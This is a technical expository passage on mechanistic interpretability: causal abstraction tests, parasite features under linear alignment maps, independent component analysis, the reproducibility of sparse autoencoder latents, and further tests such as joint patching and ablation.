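### When the inputs are too few

Restricting the map isn't enough if the test covers too few inputs. A puzzle from an online discussion of causal abstraction shows this with a map that leaves every variable unchanged. A system with two inputs, *X*₁ and *X*₂, copies *X*₁ to an intermediate variable *X*₃ and from there to the output, while *X*₂ has no effect on the output. The only inputs allowed are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

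The proposed explanation is a chain in which an input determines an intermediate variable, which determines the output. We match the chain's input to *X*₂, its intermediate variable to *X*₃ and its output to the system's output. The chain gives the right values on both allowed inputs. It also correctly predicts the effect of every intervention on *X*₃. For example, setting *X*₃ to 1 on the input (0, 0) makes the output 1 in both the chain and the system. The explanation therefore passes, even though *X*₂ does not cause *X*₃.

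On the input (1, 0) the chain predicts 0, but the system returns 1. One could defend the chain by adding the condition *X*₁ = *X*₂, on the grounds that any causal model holds only for some range of inputs. The chain's predictions would then be correct, but it would still misdescribe how the system gets its answer on (0, 0) and (1, 1). Copying *X*₂ alone from one run into the other would reveal the error, but it would create an input that the test excludes.

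### Reading along one direction and writing along another

Requiring the map to be a rotation, or just linear, rules out most of the maps in the theorem. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) find in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can make a network appear to use a variable that it doesn't use.

They begin with a thought experiment. A language model uses the number of a sentence's subject to choose between "is" and "are", and a direction in one of its layers controls this choice. They add a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. But if they patch along a direction halfway between the new neuron and the verb direction, the subject's gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

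A parasite feature passes the intervention test by combining two directions that the network itself doesn't connect. The first, a discriminative direction, separates the inputs into two groups, here by gender. The second, a steering direction, changes the output predictably when we move the activation far enough along it.

To see what linear maps add to rotations, consider swapping a single coordinate under an invertible linear map. The patched activation is

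$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(r\cdot(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}})\big)\,w, \qquad r\cdot w=1.$$

The patch reads the difference between source and base along *r* and writes it along *w*. Under a rotation, *r* and *w* must be the same direction, but under a general linear map they can differ, so the patch can read gender and write verb number. It can also amplify the difference before writing it.

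The theorem in *Parasite Features* has three assumptions. The network must have a steering direction *s* for the output in question, and a discriminative direction *d* for the input feature. The two groups must also be far enough apart compared with the variation inside each group. Write δ<sub>d</sub> for the distance that every activation exceeds on its group's side of zero along *d*, and δ<sub>s</sub> for the threshold along *s* beyond which the output is determined. The last assumption is

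$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{spread}} > \frac{\text{max}+\delta_s}{2\,\delta_d}.$$

Here *gap* is the smallest distance between any activation and a steering threshold, *spread* is the largest difference along *d* between two activations in the same group, and *max* is the largest absolute value of any activation along *s*. The directions *d* and *s* cannot coincide, but they can be perpendicular.

The proof constructs the map. If *d* and *s* are perpendicular, the map reads along *d* and writes along *d* + λ*s*, where λ lies between the two sides of the inequality. λ has to be large enough that a swap between groups carries every activation past the threshold, and small enough that a swap within a group carries none past it.

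Suppose the groups lie near −1 and +1 along *d*, with δ<sub>d</sub> = 0.9 and a spread of 0.1. Along *s*, all activations lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and the threshold is 1. Then λ can be anywhere between about 0.61 and 9. If we choose λ = 2, a swap between groups moves the activation about 4 units along *s*, well past the threshold. A swap within a group moves it at most 0.2 units, which changes nothing.

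The proof also requires the network to give the algorithm's answers on ordinary runs, a condition that isn't on the list. If an algorithm gives feminine subjects plural verbs, copying gender from one feminine subject to another should produce a plural verb. But this patch barely changes the activation, so a competent English model would still produce "is" after "the woman". The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the gender example, although the swaps between groups work.

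### The stricter conditions for rotations

A rotation can't amplify what it reads, so the second theorem in *Parasite Features* has stricter conditions. The groups must be separated along *d* by more than the steering direction requires,

$$\delta_d > \text{max}+\delta_s,$$

and the spread within a group, added up over *d* and *s*, must be less than twice the gap.

The construction patches along a direction halfway between *d* and *s*, like the mixture in the copying network. (The paper gives their difference, which by its own definitions pushes the output the wrong way. Their sum works under the same conditions.) In the numerical example above, the patch moves the activation about 1 unit along *s*, which doesn't reliably take it past the threshold, and the condition fails because 0.9 is less than 1.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the rotation would succeed. So rotations exclude some parasites,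 but not those whose discriminative direction varies strongly enough.

For the experiments, Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a class of maps between rotations and general linear maps. Each map rotates the whole activation, then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, and the intervention swaps one of those two. For single-coordinate swaps, this class allows everything that a general linear map does, because any *r* and *w* lie in a common plane and the rotation can bring that plane into the first two coordinates. The results are therefore evidence about linear maps in general, although Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe the class as only slightly more expressive than rotations.

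### Gender and verb number

The first experiment tested the gender example in Pythia-1B, without adding a neuron. The prompts, such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", all had singular subjects. The algorithm under test gives masculine subjects singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained the maps on 400 pairs of prompts at the last token of the subject. For pairs whose subjects had the same gender, the target was no change in the output.

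They measured how much a patch raised the log odds of the intended kind of verb. On 50 pairs not used in training, the more flexible map had a strong effect in many layers, with the largest in layer 4. Rotations had a less consistent effect. The table shows results for two other models at the best layer for each kind of map, converted here from logarithms to multiples.

| Model | Rotation | Rotation and linear map |
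|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | odds multiplied by 13 | by 12 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | by 8 | by 17 |

For comparison, a map trained on genuine number agreement in Pythia-1B multiplied the odds by about 74. The parasite had a weaker effect in the other two models, but a factor of 13 from a rotation is large for a rule that English doesn't have. Sutter, Yao and colleagues don't know why rotations did as well as the more flexible maps in GPT-2 Medium.

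Another experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". Although the adjectives determine the sentiment, a map could use the sentence's topic (entertainment or food) to control whether the model called the sentiment positive or negative. On new words, swaps between topics multiplied the odds of the intended label by 37 on average. But swaps within a topic also shifted the odds, so the map didn't make topic behave exactly like the proposed variable.

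### Carrying the one

Nobody would propose that a model uses gender to choose a verb's number, so a parasite of that kind is unlikely to mislead anyone. The second main experiment concerns a variable that researchers had proposed in an interpretability benchmark. They suggested that a model adding two-digit numbers computes whether the ones digits sum to more than 9 and, if so, adds 1 to the tens digit.

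The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying the carry variable from the second sum into the first should turn 91 into 81. Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99% of such sums right, but earlier attempts to find the carry variable with rotations had failed. The more flexible map found a direction that worked well on new sums, with the best results in layer 20. Further checks are needed before counting this as a success for the more flexible method.

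The first reason for doubt is that the same method could make the carry change the answer by other amounts. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained maps to add or subtract each number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, and every map reached at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible algorithm for addition would subtract 7 when a carry disappears. These results show that the map is flexible enough to find the direction whether or not the model uses it, but they don't show that the model lacks a carry variable.

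Layer 20 is also late for a carry variable. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model completes additions in the MLP of layer 18. If this also holds for the two-digit prompts used here, the model has already computed the sum by layer 20 and no longer needs the carry.

### What the intervention landscape reveals

The maps in these experiments apply their linear part to only two coordinates, so one can draw them as a plane. Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved the activation of a randomly chosen prompt to each point of the plane and recorded how the output changed. They call the resulting picture an intervention landscape.

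If the model uses gender to choose the verb's number, masculine and feminine prompts should lie in different output regions, one producing singular verbs and the other plural. The landscape for number agreement looks like this. In the landscape for the gender task, the two groups of prompts are clearly separated along one diagonal, but both lie in a region where the output doesn't change. Only movement along the other diagonal changes the verb. The landscape for the carry has the same shape, with regions on either side of the prompts where the answer rises or falls by 10.

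Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat the right angle between the two diagonals as a sign that the directions are unrelated. But the linear map stretches the plane, so angles in the picture needn't match angles in the model's own activations. Stretching does keep parallel lines parallel, and the line from one group of prompts to the other runs parallel to the boundaries between output regions. So whichever axes we choose, moving an activation along the natural difference between the groups doesn't take it across a boundary.

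They also removed the two-dimensional plane found for the carry from the layer 20 activation. Llama's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average over ten trials, with a variation of 0.13 points. The model can thus add almost as well without the plane. The small drop could still mean the plane plays a minor role, and other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a missing one, so Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result strong evidence, not proof. They couldn't run this check on the gender task because the model doesn't perform that task.

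### Which connections are spurious?

The definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally independent, a term that Sutter, Yao and colleagues don't define formally. They offer two conditions that they think are generally sufficient, though neither is necessary. The first is that the directions concern features unrelated in the training data. The second is that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect the boundary that the steering direction crosses.

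The gender example meets the first condition because verb number in English doesn't depend on gender. A carry does change the tens digit, so the carry example fails that condition, and the case against the carry direction rests on the landscape, the ablation and the success with other values of *n*. Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out that even if this direction is a parasite, Llama may still represent the carry nonlinearly. They think parasites are probably common because the conditions for them are easy to meet, but they have tested only a few tasks and call for more work on how often parasites arise.

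They regard the illusions of Makelov and colleagues, which combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one, as a special case. In a parasite, the discriminative direction may carry information that the model uses for something else, and the steering direction may be active on ordinary inputs. The patched activation can therefore resemble one the model produces on a different input, so checking for unusual activations may not reveal the parasite.

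This also changes the dispute with Wu and colleagues, who objected that a faithful direction can lie partly in the null space of the next layer. Sutter, Yao and colleagues object that the map connects two things that the model doesn't connect, and this objection doesn't rely on the null space.

In the copying network, however, we can't tell from this which direction is the parasite, because *v* and *e*₃ swap roles when we rotate the axes. The gender example avoids this ambiguity only because we know from English grammar, not from the geometry of the activations, that the two directions are unrelated.

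## Can a preferred basis be learned from the data?

We know from grammar that gender and verb number are unrelated, but we have no such outside knowledge about most directions in a network. We do have the activations, which form a cloud of points over many inputs. The shape of that cloud may fit some axes better than others, even though linear algebra treats all axes alike. How much we can learn from the shape depends on what we assume about how the activations arise.

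### Separating mixed signals

Suppose two microphones record a room where music is playing and someone is talking. Sound adds linearly, so each recording is a weighted sum of the two sources. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) uses this example to introduce independent component analysis (ICA), a method for estimating the sources from the recordings alone. If **s** holds the sources and **x** the recordings, then **x** = *A***s** for some unknown matrix *A*, whose columns are the directions we want.

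Any invertible matrix *A* can be written as *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, which is a rotation, then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation. If the sources are uncorrelated and we measure each in units that give it a variance of 1, the covariance of the recordings is *U*Σ²*U*ᵀ. The covariance therefore determines *U* and Σ but not the rotation *V*. The inner product that Park and colleagues built from the covariance of word vectors leaves a rotation undetermined for the same reason.

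The covariance alone is not enough to find the rotation. Suppose two independent sources are each spread evenly between −√3 and √3, so that the points fill a square. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the square stands on one corner. The new coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because the second must be 0 when the first reaches its maximum of about 2.45. Only axes parallel to the sides of the square give independent coordinates.

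If both sources instead follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the density of points is proportional to

$$e^{-(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the centre. The cloud is round, and its coordinates are independent along every pair of perpendicular axes. No amount of such data can reveal the original ones.

Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, gives a formula that puts numbers on this difference. It uses excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3 and therefore 0 for a Gaussian. If the sources are independent with variance 1, and *w* is a direction of length 1, then

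$$\text{kurt}(w\cdot s)=\sum_j w_j^4\,\text{kurt}(s_j).$$

For the square, the excess kurtosis is −1.2 along either source's axis, −0.75 at 30 degrees from it and −0.6 at 45 degrees, so we can find the sources by looking for the directions where it is farthest from 0. For two Gaussians it is 0 in every direction. The formula may also explain why a random rotation brought the kurtosis of the residual stream back to 3 in the experiment by Elhage and colleagues. A direction that mixes a thousand independent sources equally has a thousandth of their average excess kurtosis.

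Kurtosis is a convenient measure of non-Gaussianity, but it can miss sources that ICA could in principle recover. Forré gives the example of a source that equals *a* or −*a* with probability 1/6 each and 0 otherwise, which isn't Gaussian but has no excess kurtosis. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) states the general theorem that if the data are an invertible linear mixture of independent sources, at most one of them Gaussian, then the mixing matrix *A* is unique except for the order, sign and scale of its columns.

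A related result in Forré allows more sources than measurements. If two descriptions with independent sources fit the same data, and neither uses two parallel directions, then every direction that carries a non-Gaussian source in one also appears in the other. Independence is the doubtful assumption for language models, because a text that mentions Paris is more likely to mention France.

### What a model's predictions determine

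A trained model's predictions also constrain its representations. Suppose a language model's probabilities are proportional to exp(λ(*x*)·γ(*y*)), where λ(*x*) is a context vector and γ(*y*) is a word vector. Multiplying every context vector by an invertible matrix and every word vector by that matrix's inverse transpose leaves the probabilities unchanged. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) prove that, conversely, if two models of this kind give every word the same probability after every text, an invertible linear map turns one model's context vectors into the other's.

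The proof compares two words, *y* and *z*. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is (γ(*y*) − γ(*z*))·λ(*x*), because the normalising factor cancels. If a second model, with vectors λ′ and γ′, makes the same predictions, then

$$\big(\gamma'(y)-\gamma'(z)\big)\cdot\lambda'(x)=\big(\gamma(y)-\gamma(z)\big)\cdot\lambda(x).$$

For vectors with *M* entries, we choose *M* pairs of words and put their difference vectors into the columns of matrices *L*′ and *L*. This gives *L*′ᵀλ′(*x*) = *L*ᵀλ(*x*) for every text *x*. If both matrices are invertible, λ′(*x*) is a fixed matrix times λ(*x*). The vocabulary must contain at least *M* + 1 words with sufficiently varied vectors. GPT-2 meets this requirement easily because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

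Two models that make identical predictions can therefore differ in their final-layer representations by any linear transformation, but not by a nonlinear one. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) adds that such results relate two learned representations to each other, not to the factors that generated the data.

Two training runs never produce exactly equal predictions, and nearly equal predictions guarantee much less about how similar the representations are. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) construct pairs of classifiers that arrange the labels differently around the space. In each classifier, the representations of the inputs form one cluster per label, and each cluster points roughly towards its label's vector. As the label vectors get longer, both classifiers become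 almost certain of the same labels, so their predictions become nearly equal, but their arrangements stay different.

When the length increased from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions (0 for identical distributions) fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between their representations, which would be 1 if a linear map related them, stayed at about 0.001 or below. The divergence gives little weight to outputs to which both classifiers assign very low probability. But the proof for identical predictions uses these outputs, because their log probabilities show where an input lies relative to the other labels.

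Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, and their representations had a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. This shows that models with nearly equal loss can learn different representations. It doesn't show that models with nearly identical predictions can do so in practice, because the divergence between these two was above 1.1. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability as an open problem for layers before the last, where researchers usually search for an algorithm's variables.

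### Looking for directions that are rarely active

Many researchers think that language models represent more features than they have dimensions, and use only a few of them on any one input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that looks for such features in the activations of one layer. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a longer list *z* of non-negative numbers, called latents, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

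$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is a direction, and the latents are its weights in the sum. The set of directions is called a dictionary, and it is overcomplete because it has more directions than the space has dimensions. In the original version, training minimises

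$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\alpha\sum_i z_i.$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises latent activity. TopK SAEs drop the second term and keep only the *k* largest latents on each input.

A sparsity penalty can favor one set of axes over a rotated set, even when both reconstruct the activations perfectly. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and every activation lies on one of two axes, like (3, 0) or (0, 2). On these axes, (3, 0) needs a single coefficient of 3, so its penalty is 3. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, it needs two coefficients of size 2.12, and the penalty rises to 4.24.

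Sparsity does not fully determine the directions in practice, because SAEs that start from different random weights learn partly different ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They matched the latents one to one and counted a matched pair as shared if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too. With 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. With 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, they shared 30%.

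Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an average SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar latent in another SAE responded to fragments inside longer words.

Larger dictionaries and SAEs with more active latents shared a smaller fraction of their latents, while longer training increased the overlap. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work by Leask and colleagues also found that the features change with dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose describe how several more specific features in a larger SAE can replace one feature in a smaller one. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't determine how finely to divide a concept.

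### Which directions come back

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted the other runs that contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. A latent reappeared in 75% of runs on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the lower figures from Paulo and Belrose, who used other models and also compared encoder directions.

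In the table, stable latents reappear in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable ones in at most 5%. JumpReLU is a variant that learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

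The number of reproducible directions thus depends on how we enforce sparsity, and the most stable SAE reconstructs the activations least accurately. About 8% of the standard TopK SAE's latents were still unstable after training on ten billion tokens.

Removing stable latents from the reconstruction harmed next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The share of stable latents fell sharply in a GPT-2 with random weights, so stability depends on what the model has learned. Automatically generated explanations of latents could still score well in that random model, so a plausible explanation is weaker evidence than stability that a latent reflects something the model learned.

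The unstable part can be explained in two ways. Paulo and Belrose point to the many local optima of the training loss, in which case the loss might still have a single best solution that training fails to reach. Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that many unstable latents are different choices of axes within the same subspace. In their experiments, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also described the unstable latents of other runs well. But this subspace has an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, or more than 450 dimensions in GPT-2, so the overlap is weak evidence for their explanation.

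Their synthetic test gives clearer evidence. They generated data in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Crowding many directions into a plane is therefore enough to make them unstable, although the test doesn't establish that crowding explains all unstable latents in GPT-2.

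Concepts that need several dimensions cause a similar problem. The months form a circle in Llama, and any two non-parallel directions in the circle's plane span that plane. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) say that an SAE captures such a concept when a small, fixed group of directions spans a subspace containing it and the encoder consistently selects that group. Block-sparse featurizers learn groups of directions from the start. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) trained ten of them on the same synthetic data. A single block almost always recovered each line segment, sphere, helix or torus, but the recovery of other shapes varied with the random seed.

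### Animals and their attributes

Even a perfectly reproducible dictionary may not match the directions that the rest of the network reads. An example from an online discussion among interpretability researchers imagines a language model with directions for a thousand animals. They all lie in a 50-dimensional subspace whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. We can write the activation *a* in this subspace in two ways,

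$$a=\sum_{i=1}^{1000}c_i f_i=\sum_{j=1}^{50}c'_j f'_j,$$

with animal directions *f*<sub>i</sub> or attribute directions *f*′<sub>j</sub>. For a text about an elephant, the first sum needs one term and the second about fifty.

Suppose one circuit looks up facts about elephants and another uses size, an attribute that also applies to houses and economies. The animal description makes the elephant circuit simple, with one connection, but makes the size circuit unreadable, with a thousand. The attribute description reduces the size circuit to one connection but gives the elephant circuit fifty, making that circuit unreadable instead.

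Putting all 1,050 directions into one dictionary doesn't help, because the two sums together equal 2*a*. Halving all the coefficients would fix the sum, but then only half of the elephant circuit's input would seem to come from the elephant direction, and the other half from the attribute directions.

One objection is that the attributes are the real units here, because the model can't represent an elephant apart from its attributes. An elephant and a rabbit with the same size, fur and so on would have the same activation. The reply is that the elephant direction is still special because a circuit reads it, and that describing the model only in terms of attributes would hide this circuit, just as describing it only in terms of single neurons does. The reply seems right about understanding circuits, but the objection is right about which properties can vary independently, so the two sides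 want axes for different purposes.

An SAE with enough latents would tend to learn the animal directions, since one active latent replaces fifty. Its loss depends only on the activations, so it would learn them even if no later circuit used them. The model in this example is imaginary, so it provides no evidence of how often real models contain such overlapping descriptions.

### Searching for whole subspaces

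If individual axes are hard to identify, we can look for subspaces that each hold one variable, without choosing axes inside them. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) starts from the idea that a variable has one value at a time. If the previous word is "the", it can't be any other word. Features that exclude each other can share a subspace, while features that often occur together interfere less if their subspaces are perpendicular.

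Neighbor distance minimization (NDM) learns a rotation of the activations and divides the rotated coordinates into groups. It then adjusts the rotation to bring each activation as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each group. Suppose one variable has three values, represented by three directions in the horizontal plane, and another has two values, represented along the vertical axis. If we project the activations onto the horizontal plane, they fall on three lines, so neighbours are close. If we project them onto a vertical plane, the values of both variables combine and the points spread over the whole plane.

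To decide the sizes of the groups, NDM starts with small groups and merges any two that still share too much information. A rotation doesn't change the total entropy of the activations, so reducing the entropy within the groups makes them more independent of each other. In a toy model that stored two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, NDM recovered the two subspaces almost perfectly.

For GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn used variables that earlier circuit studies had identified. Four tests used variables from the task with Mary and John, such as the position of the repeated name, and a fifth used the year in a task about comparing dates. They patched each subspace separately and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally the effects were distributed. The coefficient is 0 when all subspaces have the same effect and approaches 1 when one subspace out of many has the entire effect.

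NDM averaged 0.71, against 0.56 for subspaces built by clustering SAE features, 0.38 for the better of two versions based on principal components, and 0.21 for random rotations. Huang and Hahn consider values above 0.6 satisfactory. The averages combine three ways of measuring the effects, two of which correct for the size or variance of the subspaces. Clustered SAE features beat NDM on 3 of the 15 comparisons. One of these was the uncorrected effect for the repeated name's identity, where they scored 0.74 and NDM scored 0.50.

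This is better evidence than a high score for a direction found by DAS, because NDM never uses the model's answers and so can't select a subspace for how well it changes them. But it doesn't show that a subspace holds only the variable tested. NDM also assumes that the subspaces are perpendicular, and whether they are depends on the choice of inner product, as with orthogonal patches.

### When a change inside a block is harmless

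If a method determines subspaces but not the axes within them, we need to know whether an explanation still holds when those axes change. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) answers this for abstractions in which each variable of the algorithm depends on one block of coordinates and every intervention sets whole blocks.

Under the permissive definition of causal abstraction, any invertible change of representation keeps an abstraction valid, provided we translate the interventions too. Zaghw and colleagues also require that, after the change, each variable still depends on its own block of coordinates and that setting the variable still means setting that block to a fixed value. They prove that a change preserves every abstraction on the given blocks exactly when it consists of an invertible map inside each block, possibly nonlinear, followed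 by a reordering of the coordinates, with the assignment of variables to blocks updated to match.

Their XOR example shows the problem with mixing blocks. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two variables with values 0 or 1, each in its own block, and replace them with *Y*₁ = *X*₁ XOR *X*₂ and *Y*₂ = *X*₂. Setting *X*₁ to 0 now requires setting *Y*₁ to 0 when *Y*₂ is 0, but to 1 when *Y*₂ is 1. No fixed value of *Y*₁ works in both cases, and reading *X*₁ also requires both new coordinates.

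A change that mixes blocks breaks at least one abstraction, but not necessarily the one we care about. Suppose the algorithm's variables are *X*₁ XOR *X*₂ and *X*₃ XOR *X*₄, with two coordinates in each block. If we replace *X*₁ with *X*₁ XOR *X*₃ and *X*₂ with *X*₂ XOR *X*₃, the first variable stays the same because *X*₃ cancels. Zaghw and colleagues also trained autoencoders independently on synthetic data. When they transferred interventions on blocks from one autoencoder to another, the interventions approximately kept their intended effects.

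The theorem takes the blocks as given, but in the copying network the dispute is over how to choose them. If we put the first two units in one block and the third in another, the rotation that produced *v* is a harmless change inside the first block. But we could also use *v* as one block and the plane perpendicular to it as the other. Both divisions pass the patching test, because in each case one block controls the output and the other has no effect.

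### How much freedom each assumption removes

| Assumption | What it settles | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The sources are uncorrelated | Stretching and shearing, from the covariance | A rotation, and the sources' scales |
| The sources are also independent, with at most one Gaussian | The rotation | Order, sign and scale |
| Two models make identical predictions | Nonlinear differences in the last layer | Any invertible linear map |
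| Few directions are active at once | Many well-separated directions, in practice | Axes in crowded subspaces, and how finely to divide concepts |
| Variables occupy independent, perpendicular subspaces | Which directions belong together, if the search succeeds | Axes inside each subspace |
| Interventions set whole blocks | Nothing about the axes, but changes inside a block no longer matter | The choice of blocks |

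Finding subspaces removes most of the freedom in choosing a basis, though it doesn't determine the axes inside each subspace. If 768 dimensions split into 12 subspaces of 64 dimensions each, rotations within the subspaces have 24,192 angles, compared with 294,528 for rotations of the whole space.

One can also apply the assumptions about activations to the copying network by hand. Its first and third units always hold the same number, so the blocks are not independent in either division. The only direction that captures all the variation is (1, 0, 1)/√2, which passes the patching test but is neither *e*₃ nor *v*.

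This choice doesn't depend on the output weights. If we change them from (0, 2, 1) to (1, 0, 0), the network still copies its input and has the same activations, so any method that uses only activations will give the same answer. But patching *e*₃ now doesn't change the output, because the output depends only on the first unit.

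## What further evidence can decide between rival explanations?

Researchers can't tell from activations alone which directions a network uses, and too many directions pass the test of patching one variable at a time. They have several further tests, and in the copying network we can work out exactly which directions each one excludes. Often a test excludes neither of the two directions in dispute.

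### Patching several variables together

The IIA can include runs that patch several variables at once, each from its own source. Early work on interchange interventions patched only one variable at a time. In a forum post comparing ways to test such explanations, Erik Jenner and colleagues show what single-variable patching can miss.

In a version of their example, a network has five identical units that each check whether the input lies between 5 and 10, and the network outputs the majority result. The proposed algorithm has two variables for "at least 5", two for "at most 10" and one for both conditions together. It outputs True if at least four of the five are true.

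Patching any single unit leaves the network's majority unchanged, and changing any single variable leaves the algorithm's answer unchanged, because a number in the range makes all five variables true and a number outside it makes only two true. The algorithm therefore has an IIA of 1 for these single changes. But suppose the base input is 7 and we set both "at least 5" variables to their values for the source input 1. Only three variables remain true, so the algorithm answers False, while three of the network's five units still output True, so the network answers True.

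In the copying network, the joint patch that gives 9 likewise rules out two independent copies of *X*, but it doesn't determine the axes of the algorithm with the subtraction. Joint patching also can't be used when an algorithm has only one intermediate variable, as in the experiments on name position and on gender.

A failed joint patch is also hard to interpret. Jenner and colleagues point out that values taken from different inputs can form a combination that never occurs normally. A later part of the network that depends on both values may take a value that no single input produces. A network could follow the proposed algorithm on every real input and still mishandle such a combination.

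### Deleting a direction

If a network depends on the variable stored along a direction, deleting that direction should damage its behaviour. To ablate a unit vector *v*, we subtract the activation's component along it, which turns *h* into *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*. Ablation can reveal directions that steer the output when we change them but normally play no part in producing it. For example, Llama added almost as well without the plane that controlled the carry, which is evidence that it doesn't normally depend on that plane to add.

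In the copying network, ablation excludes nothing that patching had accepted. The output after the ablation is

$$y = x - x\,(v\cdot w_1)(v\cdot w_2),$$

which is 0 for every direction that passes the patching test, because the product is then 1. Ablating *v* is the same as patching it from the input 0, so the two tests can't disagree. Yet ablating the whole plane of the first two units, which contains (1, 1, 0)/√2, leaves the output at *x*. Ablating (1, 1, 0)/√2 alone turns (*x*, 0, *x*) into (*x*/2, −*x*/2, *x*), which activates the second unit and makes it cancel the third. A researcher who ablates only the direction will conclude that the network needs it, and one who ablates the plane will conclude the opposite.

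Backup components cause the reverse error. Sutter and colleagues' work on parasite features cites studies by McGrath and colleagues and by Rushing and Nanda in which language models compensated for ablated components. In the three-connection path in GPT-2, removing any two connections ruined the model's accuracy but removing any one hardly changed it, so someone who tested them one by one would have dismissed all three. Ablating the backups at the same time avoids this error, but we have to know where they are.

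### New inputs and control searches

Another test is to learn the alignment map on some names, sentence templates or tasks and measure the IIA on others. This excludes maps that have memorised their training examples, such as the flexible nonlinear maps that failed on new names. It can't decide between the passing directions in the copying network, because they all pass for every pair of inputs. It also doesn't exclude the disputed MLP direction in GPT-2 or the direction that linked gender to verb number, since both kept working on new examples. A failure is ambiguous too, because the network may handle the new inputs by a different mechanism, and the explanation could still be right about the original ones.

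Control searches estimate how high a score the method would reach even if the proposed explanation were false. One control repeats the search on an untrained network of the same design. If the score is nearly as high there, the map probably performs the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network. But an untrained network isn't a neutral baseline, since the most flexible maps fitted Pythia models with random weights better than some of the trained ones. This control could also miss a map that exploits something the model learned for another purpose, such as the difference between masculine and feminine subjects.

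Searching the trained network for an absurd algorithm avoids that problem. If the search succeeds, as it did for gender and verb number, the method can produce a convincing result for a variable that the network doesn't use. A plausible variable found by the same method may still be one that the network uses. The control is most informative when the absurd algorithm closely resembles the plausible one, as with the rule that changes a sum by 7 instead of 10 when a carry disappears.

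### Weights and simplicity

The weights show which parts of a network can write along a direction and which can read from it. In the copying network, this rules out the first unit's axis, which nothing reads, and the second unit's axis, which nothing writes to. It doesn't rule out *e*₃ or (1, 1, 0)/√2. The input reaches (1, 1, 0)/√2 only through the first unit and leaves it only through the second, but this counts against that direction only if the units are the network's real parts, and nothing in a linear network singles them out.

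Wu and colleagues checked which attention heads in GPT-2 write the position of the repeated name. They ran DAS on the outputs of the layer 8 heads together, leaving out one head at a time. Leaving out head 6 or head 10 lowered the IIA most, and the earlier analysis by Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified the same two heads. Agreement between the two methods is better evidence than the IIA alone.

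Weights are often hard to interpret, however. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues write that the weights of a network trained on hierarchical equality give "no insight" into whether the network implements the pairwise program. Weights also show only how a unit could affect the output. The second unit of the copying network has the largest output weight but contributes nothing to any normal output.

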